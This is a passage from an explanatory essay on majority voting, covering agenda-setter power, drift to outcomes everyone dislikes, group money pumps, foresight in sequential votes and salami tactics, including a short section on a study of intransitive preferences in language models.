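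After *k* votes, the limit is *d* + 2*kr*. For the triangle, the limits after the first three votes are 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73. The sequence in the table comes fairly close, reaching 0.58, 1.00 and 1.53.

With only three voters, the yolk takes up much of the triangle formed by their ideal points. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points in most groups, and probably to shrink as groups grow. When the yolk is small, an agenda setter needs many more rounds of voting to move the group far from most members' ideal points.

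Moving towards the centre is much easier. From any position more than 2*r* away, the group can return to the centre in one vote and reach any point closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two. The setter in the triangle therefore succeeds only while nobody else can make a proposal.

### Why small changes slow a group down

The proposals in the triangle also become more drastic. The first moves the group 0.58 units, the second 1.15 and the third 2.31, back and forth across the triangle. Members might well object to changes on this scale, or have a rule against them.

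Feld and colleagues calculate what happens if each proposal can be no more than a fixed distance from the status quo. In their example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and the maximum distance is 6.

| Distance from centre before the vote | Greatest possible distance after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

The rule makes no difference at a distance of 2, but at 30 it cuts the possible increase to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The further out the group is, the more of the nearby points a majority would reject.

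These figures follow the formula √(*d*² + 2*rs*), which gives the greatest distance after a vote when the maximum step is *s*. Each vote therefore adds at most 2*rs*, or 12 in this example, to the square of the distance. A setter needs at least 15 votes to take the group from the centre to a distance of 30 without the step limit, and at least 75 with it.

Even that may overstate what the setter can achieve. Feld and colleagues suspect, but did not try to prove, that a step limit eventually stops all outward movement in two dimensions, though not in three or more.

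Voters must also respond to tiny improvements. In the version of the triangle where proposals stop 1% short, the first proposal brings voters 1 and 2 only 0.003 units closer to their ideal points. If voters supported a change only when it brought them at least 0.08 units closer, no proposal could beat the centre. The largest improvement that two voters can both get is 0.077 units, from a proposal halfway between their ideal points, 0.5 units from each.

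### The order of votes

So far, each winning proposal has become the new status quo before the next one appears. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally choose among the proposals first and only then vote on whether the winner should replace the status quo. Because the final proposal has to beat the existing status quo, no single agenda of this kind can produce drift.

The protection lasts only until the next agenda, because a proposal the committee adopts in March is the status quo in April. The group can still go through the three votes in the triangle over three meetings, even if each meeting follows the parliamentary order.

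A setter also has less power when members know the whole agenda in advance. They can then work out where each vote leads, and may reject a proposal they like because of what would follow. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if everyone votes this way, the group cannot end at a point that the status quo covers.

One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. In the four-option example from the first section, *c* covers *d* because *c* beats *d* and also beats *a*, the only option that *d* beats. Whenever every member prefers one option to another, the preferred option covers the other, because any majority that ranks the worse option above some third option must also rank the better one above it.

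The starting state therefore covers every state that would count as drift, so Shepsle and Weingast's result rules them all out. The options that no other option covers form the *uncovered set*, and none of them is Pareto-dominated. Feld and colleagues add that if the agenda is known in advance and voters plan ahead, the group can end at most 4*r* further from the centre than it started, however long the agenda is.

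These results concern agendas in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds of agenda. Even when voters plan ahead, the agenda has more influence on the outcome if it can take any form that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

### Proposals that nobody chooses

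If no one controls the agenda, a group is much less likely to move far from the centre. Suppose each proposal is a point chosen at random from a wide area, and the group adopts it if a majority prefers it to the status quo.

Because of the geometry that limits agenda control, a group that moves away from the centre will also usually come back. When the status quo is ten yolk radii from the centre, at least 73% of the points that would beat it, measured by area, are closer to the centre. At 30 radii, at least 91% are. The remaining points are at most two radii further out than the status quo.

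John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel, who introduced the yolk in 1984, likewise concluded that majority voting on random proposals tends to keep a group near the centre.

This differs from the pit of losses in the previous section, where random proposals can ruin everyone, because the two models treat proposals differently. In the ViSE model, a proposal adds gains and losses to what members already have, and in a bad environment the losses are larger on average no matter how much the group has already lost. In the spatial model, a proposal moves the group to a new position, and when the current position is bad, most of the positions that can win a majority are better.

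### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments support the view that open committees usually stay near the centre. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-member committees choose a point on a plane by majority vote. The chosen point determined how much money each member received. Payments differed between members, who could not tell one another the amounts. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with the predictions of more than a dozen theories.

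When the payments created an unbeaten point, that point was the best predictor of the committee's decision. When no such point existed, the decisions were still more predictable than some theoretical work suggests. The results differed considerably between committees playing for high stakes and those playing for much lower ones.

The rule for ending the voting mattered too. In 17 of the 40 committees in the first series, at least one proposal defeated five or more alternatives without becoming the final decision. An earlier experiment by Peter Halfpenny and Michael Taylor had ended the voting as soon as a proposal won five times. If Fiorina and Plott had used this rule and the members had behaved the same way, those 17 committees would have reached different decisions.

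Drift involves a series of decisions by the same group. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two sets of preferences from the original study, but had each committee make several decisions over time. The results moved away from the unbeaten point, the one that no alternative could defeat in a majority vote. As in earlier work, whether such a point existed made no noticeable difference to behaviour. This weakens the case that committees will settle at the centre and stay there, although a committee can leave an unbeaten point without making every member worse off.

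Committees that choose from a fixed list may be less predictable. McKelvey and Ordeshook report that in their vote-trading experiments, committees chose the unbeaten option less than half the time. They also describe experiments by Isaac and Plott in which committees failed to choose it, possibly because the chair controlled the procedure.

Plott and Levine (1978) studied control of the agenda directly in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They belonged to a flying club that was going to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the meeting's agenda.

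They had members vote between groups of options rather than individual ones. One member might vote for the group that contains their favourite, while another votes against the group that contains their least favourite. The model assumes that members choose between such rules partly at random, and it predicts how a given grouping of the options will affect the result. Laboratory experiments then indicated that the club's decision was not an accident.

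*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among members. It was not yet known how far it extended to other settings. The experiments show that an agenda can change which option wins, but McKelvey's theorem allows a setter to do much more.

### Who makes the proposals

A member who controls the agenda has no reason to cause drift knowingly, because they too would end up worse off than at the start. Voter 1 in the triangle can do much better with two votes. The first, as before, moves the group to just short of (0.50, −0.29), with the support of voters 1 and 2. Voter 1 then proposes (0, 0), their own ideal point. Voter 3 supports this because it reduces the distance to voter 3's ideal point from 1.15 to 1. Voters 2 and 3 are now both further from their ideal points than they were at the centre, but the group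 has not drifted, because voter 1 has exactly the outcome they wanted.

Members who take turns proposing can also avoid drift if they are free to propose anything and know what the others will accept. A proposer who chooses their favorite among the proposals that would pass will never choose a Pareto-dominated state. If every member preferred some other state, that state would win at least the same votes, and the proposer would prefer it.

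In the opening example, members 2 and 3 accepted the third proposal only because the alternative was worse. If either had been free to make any proposal, the two could have restored the starting position or done even better at member 1's expense.

Drift is therefore more likely when members can only vote yes or no on the proposals put to them. Those proposals may come from a random process, as in the ViSE model, from a succession of members who each put forward a pet project without looking for anything better, or from an outsider who is not affected by the result.

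## Group money pumps, and whether looking ahead prevents them

An outsider can take money from a group with a majority cycle by charging it a little for each step around the cycle. Philosophers use the same scheme, called a *money pump*, to argue that a rational person cannot have preferences that run in a circle. But a group can lose money this way even when no member's preferences run in a circle.

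Members could try to protect themselves by considering later votes before casting the current one. How well this works depends on what they are voting on and who makes the proposals.

### Pumping one person

Suppose a collector prefers painting *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, and will pay a small fee for any swap she likes. She owns *z*. A dealer offers her *y*, then *x*, then *z* again, and she accepts each swap. She ends up with the painting she began with but has paid three fees, and the dealer can start again.

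The essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quotes a description of this as being "predictably parted from your money for nothing". It questions whether money pumps prove as much as people think, because their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. This pump works only if the collector judges each offer on its own and keeps dealing with someone who has already taken her through half the cycle of trades.

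### Pumping a group

In the four-option example from the first section, the group moved from *c* to *b*, from *b* to *a*, and from *a* to *d*, by two votes to one each time. Now suppose there is a fourth motion to restore *c*, and every member is charged a fee of 0.1 units whenever a motion passes. The table shows the amounts from the opening example minus the fees.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
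|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Move to *b* | +0.9 | +0.9 | −4.1 | 1 and 2 |
| Move to *a* | +1.8 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 1 and 3 |
| Move to *d* | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 2 and 3 |
| Return to *c* | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The group is back where it started, and everyone has paid four fees. This is a *group money pump*, a series of trades, each approved by the group's voting rule, that returns the group to its starting point with less money.

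The fees could be much higher. Each supporter gains one unit from each of the first three moves and two from the last, so a dealer could charge each member almost five units per circuit without losing a vote.

The dealer can also do without *d*, because members 2 and 3 would vote to go straight from *a* back to *c*, completing the cycle in three votes. The group then has *c* minus three fees, which every member ranks below *c* without the fees. Any majority cycle therefore turns into drift if going round it costs every member something, as long as the cost is too small to change anyone's vote. The money need not go to a dealer. For example, a council that keeps replacing one street layout with another pays its contractors for every change.

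### Irrational, or only exploitable

The collector loses because her own preferences are faulty, but no member of the group has such a fault. Member 1 ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *d* throughout, so nobody could pump member 1 alone. The cycle appears only in the results of the votes, which are not anybody's preferences. On this view, the group is exploitable but not irrational, because only someone who has preferences can be irrational.

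This defence is less convincing for a group that acts as a unit. A company signs contracts, owns property and answers for its decisions, so people who deal with it take its votes to show what it wants. If those votes form a cycle, the company loses money just as the collector does, and all its members would agree afterwards that passing nothing would have been better.

The fault lies in the voting procedure, which turns three members' consistent rankings into an outcome that all three reject. Whether we call the group itself irrational makes little practical difference, because the members end up poorer either way.

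### Committees in which everyone has a veto

Nobody can pump a group in which every member can veto any change, for the same reason that a unanimity rule prevents drift.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that has to agree on a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is included. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the other way round, because one of them always objects.

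The committee's preferences are *incomplete*. It prefers neither of these two pizzas to the other and keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent customer would swap freely and would always swap for a small discount. The committee might refuse even with the discount, if the member who would lose a topping cares more about the topping than the money.

The three members in the four-option example agree on only one comparison, that *c* is better than *d*. If each member had a veto, the group would move from *d* to *c* and otherwise stay where it was.

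Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycle. The smallest committee that can represent them may have fewer members than the real one. For instance, two people who rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* would accept and refuse the same trades as the original three. Mathematicians call this smallest number of members the *order dimension*. It is two both here and in the pizza example.

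A veto committee's final choice depends on the order in which it receives offers. Wentworth compares such a committee to a financial market where traders make a deal only if none of them loses. Past deals determine each trader's current wealth, so two markets with the same prices can hold different investments. No single scale of preferences describes what such a market does, but nobody can money-pump it.

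Giving each member a veto protects the committee from money pumps, but it can also block trades that would benefit every member. Suppose the committee has a pepperoni pizza, and both members would like a larger one. A waiter offers to exchange it for a mushroom pizza and then to exchange that for a large pepperoni pizza. Both members would gain from the two swaps together, but one would veto the first and the other would veto the second. A reply to *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, raises this objection against members who compare each offer only with what they have. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) accepts the distinction between avoiding money pumps and taking every certain gain, and adds that many real systems do the first but far fewer do the second.

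Some philosophers think incomplete preferences can lead to a loss. Someone with no preference between *A* and *B* might swap *A* for *B*, and then *B* for a slightly worse version of *A*. One proposed defence is to refuse anything worse than what one has already given up. Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, replies that *A* is no longer available when the second offer is made, so it gives no reason to refuse. He assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, and defends this assumption separately.

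Members 2 and 3 are in this position at the third vote of the four-option example. They can have *a* or *d*, but not *c*. If they refused *d* because everyone ranks it below *c*, the group would avoid drift, but the two of them would be left with *a*, which they like even less.

### One language model with several rankings

A single language model's choices can also form a cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models with publicly available parameters pairs of items from four lists of 50. Depending on the list, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice in a car accident.

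In the accident dilemmas, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. One such cycle could be a random error. But if all the answers came from a single ranking plus independent errors, a model that picks *i* over *j* 70% of the time and *j* over *k* 80% of the time would have to pick *i* over *k* at least 80% of the time, the higher of the two rates. In nearly every combination of model and list, the answers broke this rule more than chance could explain. The inconsistency remained even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

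Chawla and colleagues then tried a different explanation, in which the model draws one of up to five consistent rankings before each answer. They fitted this explanation to some of the pairs and used it to predict the answers to the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, and the improvement was largest for the accident dilemmas and half-lives.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. For Gemma 3 12B, a single ranking was enough on three of the four lists, yet its answers on those lists were still significantly inconsistent. On factual questions, several rankings may just mean persistent confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also cannot rule out errors correlated across items, and they have not confirmed the rankings independently.

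If the explanation is right, one model may be easier to pump than a voting group, because two rankings only have to disagree, whereas a group's majority preferences have to form a cycle. Suppose a model uses one ranking for 70% of its answers and another for the remaining 30%, and the two disagree about *x* and *y*. A dealer repeatedly offers to swap whichever item the model has for the other, for a fee. The model takes an average of 1/0.3 (about 3.3) offers to give up the item it usually prefers and 1/0.7 (about 1.4) to swap back. After about five offers, on average, it has paid two fees and has its original item again.

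Asking the model the same question many times and acting on its most common answer would prevent this, because the same item would win nearly every time. But the model would then be deciding by majority vote among its own answers. If those answers come from three equally common rankings that form a cycle, the dealer can pump the model just as he can pump the group. Acting only when all the answers agree would instead make the model like a committee in which every member has a veto.

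These are consequences of the mixture model that the experiment did not test. Chawla and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than trades, and a model that can see its earlier answers in a conversation might stick to one ranking.

### Voters who look ahead

The group pump works on *myopic* voters, who compare each proposal only with the status quo. A dealer running the pump must predict how the members will vote, and members who know as much as the dealer can make the same predictions. *Farsighted* voters make these predictions and consider which later votes a proposal will lead to.

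Suppose the three members know one another's rankings and know that they will vote on *b*, then *a*, then *d*, and then stop. They can work out how to vote by working backward from the last vote, a method called *backward induction*.

- **Third vote, on *d*.** A majority would replace *a* with *d*, but would keep *b* or *c*.
- **Second vote, on *a*.** Everyone knows that *a* would later give way to *d*. If the group has *b*, the real choice is between *b* and *d*, and members 1 and 2 keep *b*. If it has *c*, the real choice is between *c* and *d*, and everyone keeps *c*.
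- **First vote, on *b*.** Whichever option wins now will survive to the end. Members 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, so *b* passes.

The group stops at *b*, and the dealer collects only one fee. Member 1 ranks *a* first but votes against it in the second vote because choosing it would lead to *d*. This agrees with Shepsle and Weingast's result in the previous section, which rules out drift when members plan ahead on an agenda of this kind. Member 3 still ends up four units worse off than at the start.

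Members can reason this way only if they know the list of proposals and there is a last vote to start from. If anyone can add another motion, or if the meetings never end, members have to guess what will follow.

Voters may also be reluctant to vote against something they openly support. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) cites earlier work suggesting that members of Congress voted honestly on the Powell amendment because they would have found it hard to explain a vote against it to their constituents. But some members seem to have voted honestly and others strategically.

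### Deciding one issue at a time

Looking ahead can fail completely when a group splits a decision into separate issues. Xia, Conitzer and Lang's *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (2011) studies groups that settle several yes-or-no issues by majority vote, in a fixed order and without reopening any. All the voters know everyone's preferences and use backward induction.

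In their introductory example, three residents vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. Resident 1 wants both, but prefers a tennis court alone to a pool alone. The other two want a tennis court only if there is no pool. Resident 1 therefore votes against the pool to get the court. If everyone voted honestly, the group would build only the pool.

With three issues, such reasoning can produce a result that everybody dislikes. Suppose each of the four options from before stands for one combination of decisions, and the three members rank these four as they did before. All three rank the other four combinations at the bottom.

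| First issue | Second issue | Third issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | *c* |
| No | No | Yes | *b* |
| No | Yes | No | *a* |
| Yes | No | No | *d* |

The group starts at *c* and would stay there if it rejected all three proposals. But if it rejected the first two, members 1 and 2 would pass the third and get *b*. Members 1 and 3 can foresee this and prefer *a* to *b*, so they would pass the second proposal. Rejecting the first proposal therefore leads to *a*. Passing it leads to *d*, because everyone would then reject the other two proposals. Members 2 and 3 prefer *d* to *a*, so they pass the first proposal.

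The group has moved to *d* in a single step, with every voter fully informed and planning ahead. The three-step minimum from the first section does not apply, because members 2 and 3 approved a change they liked less than the status quo. They did so because the status quo would not have survived the next two votes.

With more issues, the outcome can be much worse. With *p* issues, there are 2*ᵖ* combinations, and Xia and colleagues prove that the winner can be Pareto-dominated by all but about *p*(*p* + 1)/2 of them. For ten issues, this means that every voter may prefer about 970 of the 1,024 combinations to the winner. Even the voter who ranks the winner highest may rank only six combinations below it. The proof requires at least 2*p*² + 1 voters, which is 201 for ten issues.

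Voters who look ahead can also produce a worse outcome than voters who vote honestly. Xia and colleagues compare strategic and honest voting when each voter's opinion on an issue may depend on earlier decisions but not on later ones. With ten issues, at least one voter always ranks the honest-voting winner above 31 or more other combinations of decisions, but strategic voting can produce a winner that every voter ranks above nine others at most.

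Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues show that, with enough voters, there are preferences for which every order produces a winner near the bottom of everybody's ranking. But if all voters consider each issue more important than all the later ones together, at least half of them rank the winner in the top half.

These results concern worst-case preferences and don't show how often such preferences occur. But they do show that well-informed, farsighted voters don't always avoid a series of votes that leads to an outcome they all reject.

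### When each decision becomes the next status quo

Governments and committees often return to the same question. The option they chose last time stays in force until they replace it, and nobody sets the full list of proposals in advance.

Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo analyse a simple version in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (2004; published in *Econometrica* in 2006). Members take turns proposing a policy, and the group votes on each proposal immediately. A proposal that passes becomes the status quo for the next round, and the policy in force after the last round takes effect. Members know who will propose and when, and they vote according to the final policy each result would lead to.

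If one option beats every other in a two-way vote, the group chooses it, as long as a majority of members get to propose something or one proposer likes that option best. If no option beats all the others, the last proposer can become very powerful.

Suppose each of five members has a project that gives its owner four units and costs every member one, including the owner. The group starts with no projects. Myopic voters could drift in three votes:

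| | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 | Members 4 and 5 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Projects 1, 2 and 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Projects 1 and 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| All five projects | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3, 4 and 5 |

Now suppose the members are farsighted and member 5 makes the last proposal. If there are still no projects at that point, member 5 needs two more votes and can get them by including two other members' projects, so the group would build three. But member 5 and the two members left out, who together form a majority, would rather pay for only member 5's project.

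They can do this by first passing, say, projects 1 and 2. In the last round, member 5 proposes replacing both with project 5. Members 3 and 4 agree, because they would pay for one project instead of two. So they vote for a pair of projects they don't want, knowing the pair will be replaced.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that the last proposer gets their own project and nothing else if they can propose more than once or if the number of proposers exceeds a bare majority. In a large group, the last proposer almost certainly prevails even if members have little idea of who will propose and when.

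The other four members each end with one unit less than they started with, but member 5 ends with three more, so foresight has prevented drift here.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a single agenda setter who makes all the proposals and adapts each one to the current status quo. They show that the setter always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting point, even if the voters are farsighted and the setter cannot promise anything about future proposals. This requires a wide enough range of possible policies, which the usual models of dividing money or choosing a point in space provide. McKelvey's conclusion about the power of agenda setters therefore does not depend on myopic voters.

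### Good changes that foresight prevents

Farsighted members may also refuse a step that would benefit all of them. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study decisions that change who holds power later.

For example, suppose two partners in a firm each earn 5, and a third person, who earns nothing from the firm, can join only if both partners agree. If the third person joined, the three would earn 6, 6 and 3. But the newcomer would also get a vote, and would form a majority with partner 1 to change the shares to 7 for partner 1, 3 for partner 2 and 5 for the newcomer. Partner 2 foresees this and refuses to admit anyone, so the shares stay at 5, 5 and 0, even though all three people would prefer 6, 6 and 3.

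The example fits two general conclusions that Acemoglu and colleagues draw. Groups often resist a change that would make them better off, because it would lead to further changes. An arrangement can also last even though enough people to overturn it would prefer an alternative, because that alternative would not be stable.

The effect can occur without a shift in power. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study negotiators whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. They find that the negotiators disagree more often than they would if their decisions did not affect the status quo.

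In a simplified case, two parties must both agree to any change in public spending, which is currently low. This year, each would gain one unit from raising it. In later years, the first party would gain 0.1 units a year from high spending and the second would lose 0.1. The first party would never agree to lower spending again, so the second refuses the increase if it cares about more than the next ten years.

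If the annual loss were only 0.01 units, the second party might still refuse, but only if it cared about more than a hundred years. Dziuda and Loeper likewise find in their fuller model that negotiators who are patient enough can deadlock completely, however similar their preferences are. They suggest that this helps explain why legislators are slow to respond to economic shocks.

A group can therefore be stuck in a Pareto-dominated state without having taken any steps. As in a group that drifted there, all the members would have preferred another state that was available.

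### Agendas that the voters write themselves

Foresight works better when members can use it to shape the agenda as well as to vote. In a model by Dutta and colleagues, any member can add an option to the agenda. Members anticipate what others will add later, and the group votes only once nobody would gain from adding another option.

Their first example is Condorcet's cycle from the previous section, with *x* as the status quo. The group votes on the latest additions first. If someone proposes *z*, it would defeat *x* in a direct vote. But member 1, who ranks *x* first, can add *y*. *y* then defeats *z*, and *x* defeats *y*. The members can see that every proposal leads back to *x*, so they may as well keep it.

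More generally, Dutta and colleagues prove that if the voting rule never selects an option that another option on the agenda dominates, then no possible option Pareto-dominates the outcome. Suppose the original agenda would produce a dominated option. Someone could add the option that everyone prefers to it. The rule would then have to select something else, and at least one member would prefer that new outcome. Stopping at the original agenda would therefore not be an equilibrium.

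Farsighted voting meets this condition when each winner faces the next option on the agenda. In the five-project example, a group that starts with none would build three, the fewest that can win a majority. The group would lose three units overall, compared with one when member 5 has the last word, but it would still avoid building all five.

Honest voting does not meet the condition. Dutta and colleagues construct a six-option case in which members plan the agenda carefully but vote honestly, and the group may choose an option that every member likes less than another on the agenda. All the members still rank the result above the status quo, so this is not drift.

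The theorem also depends on members being free to propose anything. In elections, people can usually decline to stand, so voters can't put every option on the ballot. In related work, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton found cases in which candidates' decisions about whether to run lead to a Pareto-dominated result, even though the voting rule never selects a dominated candidate from those who run.

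## Salami tactics

Rotating losses may arise by chance, but a planner can also cause them on purpose. Someone who wants a change that a group would refuse outright can propose it in parts, chosen so that nobody stops them. This is usually called *salami tactics*.

The planner is often someone outside the group, such as a government dealing with a workforce, and so does not share the members' losses.

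The phrase goes back at least to the late 1940s, according to *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021). Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists, claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. He described an intruder who begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then goes further by tiny degrees, so that no single move triggers the response the other side has promised.

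Rákosi divided his opponents so that those he attacked stood alone, whereas Schelling's intruder divides the demand and faces the same opponent throughout.

### Dividing the demand

Suppose a developer wants a garden that is worth 30 units to the residents who share it. Organising opposition leaves the residents 5 units worse off, however much of the garden is at stake. If the developer asks for all of it, they will oppose the request, because they lose 5 units to save 30. If the developer asks for a tenth at a time, they would lose 5 units to save 3, so they let each request pass. After ten requests, the developer has the whole garden.

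The fixed cost is essential, because the residents would oppose every small slice if doing so cost only half a unit. In a committee, the main cost is the effort of working out what a proposal does and persuading enough other members to reject it, since voting no takes almost no effort.

The residents should also consider later slices. Maass includes this in a model of two rival states. One state makes a change without the other's consent, a *fait accompli*, and the other decides whether to retaliate. It accepts the change if it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence.

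The same comparison works for the garden. Let *p* be the chance, in the residents' view, that the developer will go on to take the other nine tenths, and *q* the chance that opposing the first slice succeeds. If success would end the whole scheme, they can expect to save

*q* × (3 + 27*p*).

If opposition is certain to succeed, they should fight when *p* exceeds 2/27, or about 7%. If it succeeds only half the time, *p* must exceed 26%. But if success stops only the present slice and the developer can apply again next month, the 27 drops out of the calculation, and fighting is never worth the 5 units it takes.

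The residents could announce that they will fight every slice. If the developer believed them, that would be enough to prevent the applications. But fighting the next application would still cost the residents 5 and save them 3. The developer knows this, so the threat is not credible.

Maass lists five conditions that make salami tactics attractive to a state. Retaliating would do the rival great harm, the rival would struggle to reverse the change, and the state loses little by making it. The rival has little fear of further moves, while the state expects to gain more later. The state can influence some of these conditions, for example by claiming limited aims. Schelling noted that an intruder who meets resistance can pretend the trespass was accidental or unauthorised, and so avoid openly backing down.

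### Dividing the opponents

Under majority rule, a planner may not need to keep the slices small, as long as a majority gains from each one. In the opening example, the first two proposals passed separately, but they would have failed in a single combined vote because members 2 and 3 would each have lost three units.

Salami tactics can also help pass a useful reform. Wei (1997), in *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, finds that a majority may block a beneficial reform proposed all at once but accept it in stages, because the stages can split the opposition.

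Suppose a country has three industries of equal size, all protected from imports. Opening an industry to imports makes each person who works in it three units worse off and everyone else two units better off. The government wants to open industries 1 and 2.

| | Industry 1 | Industry 2 | Industry 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open industry 1 only | −3 | +2 | +2 | 2 and 3 |
| Open industry 2 only | +2 | −3 | +2 | 1 and 3 |
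| Open both in one vote | −1 | −1 | +4 | 3 |

The combined reform fails in a single vote, although its gains exceed its losses. It passes when it is split into two votes. If the government then opened industry 3 as well, everyone would be one unit better off than at the start. The same three stages would produce drift with the amounts from the opening example. Wei adds that when voters prefer both the staged reform and the single package to no reform, the package is often more popular and more efficient.

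The workers in industries 1 and 2 could agree to vote against both openings. Each would then end at zero instead of −1. But the votes come one after the other. Once the proposal to open industry 1 has failed, its workers are safe, and they gain two units by voting to open industry 2. The workers in industry 2 can predict this, so they have no reason to keep the agreement in the first vote.

Industry 1 would keep its promise if breaking it meant forfeiting a deposit of more than two units per worker. Dividing the opponents therefore works best when they cannot make binding promises to one another or arrange compensation.

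### A reformer who can switch majorities

A planner may even win a majority for a plan that leaves most voters worse off. Dewatripont and Roland (1992), in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, study a government that wants to reform an industry during the transition from central planning to a market economy. To make the industry efficient, it must cut jobs and make the remaining employees work harder. The government controls the agenda and wants to leave the workers as few of their advantages as possible, but the workers have to approve its plans. Dewatripont and Roland compare unanimity with majority rule, over one period and over two.

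The following numbers illustrate the majority case. An enterprise has three equally large groups of workers. Their jobs are better than any they could find elsewhere, by four units a year for groups A and B and six for group C. The government can make one proposal this year and, if that fails, another next year. A group votes for a proposal only if passing it would leave the group at least one unit better off than rejecting it.

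| | A | B | C | Votes in favour | Government saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform in either year | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Plan for year 2, if the first fails | +1 | +1 | −6 | A and B | 4 |
| Plan for year 1 | +2 | −8 | −5 | A and C | 11 |

The reasoning starts with the second year. If the first plan has failed, the government will propose dismissing group C without compensation and paying A and B one unit each. It will choose C because C's jobs cost the most. A and B will vote for this, and no one can punish them for it in a later vote.

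In the first year, the government instead proposes that group C leave at once with severance pay of seven units, five less than the 12 it would have gained by staying for two years. Group B loses its whole advantage for both years, and group A receives two units. Group C votes yes because losing five is better than losing six, and group A votes yes because two is better than one. The plan passes, and B and C, two thirds of the workforce, are worse off than if nothing had changed.

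The same plan would fail in a final vote against no reform. B would reject it, and so would C, who would no longer have a second year to fear. The government could still win a final vote by dismissing C for both years without compensation and giving A and B one unit each. It would then save 10 units and harm only a minority, whereas by threatening a second vote it saves 11 and harms a majority.

In Dewatripont and Roland's similar account, a group that expects to be in the minority tomorrow may make concessions today, and the government can use that group's votes to take advantages away from another group. Their companion paper, *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy* (1991), calls this a threat to switch majorities. They conclude that democratic constraints may hinder efficient reform less than people suppose, which benefits a reformer but not group B.

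In this example, the threat would not work if decisions had to be unanimous. Group C would veto its own dismissal in the second year, so it would have no reason to accept a loss in the first.

Group A gains from the plan, so not every group is worse off. But a small change to the example makes every group lose. Suppose the advantage is worth six units a year to every group, and the government would choose by lot which group to dismiss next year. Each group then has one chance in three of losing six units and two chances in three of gaining one, an average loss of 1.33. Groups A and C will therefore accept a first-year plan that takes all 12 units from B and costs A and C a third of a unit each, because that is one unit less than their average loss under the lottery. Every group ends up worse off than at the start after a single vote, even though all of them looked ahead.

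For this to work, A and C must believe that the government will come back if they refuse and leave them alone if they agree. If the government could return in the second year anyway, conceding would gain them nothing. In the original example, group C was safe because it had already left with its money.

### Land taken in small pieces

The systematic evidence on salami tactics comes from territorial disputes, where the victims do not vote but must decide whether resisting is worth it. The political scientist Dan Altman studied 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war.

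Altman writes that conquest has become "smaller, more targeted, and less violent", as quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory*. Maass cites Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threat. That comparison counts only successes, so it does not show how likely a seizure is to succeed. Altman also finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

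Not every small seizure is a slice of something larger. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land does little to explain these attempts since 1945. They trace many of them to career incentives within armed forces, whose members seize territory to be seen doing so. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. Such places are easy to take and seldom worth a war, so success there may be weak evidence that salami tactics work where the stakes are higher.

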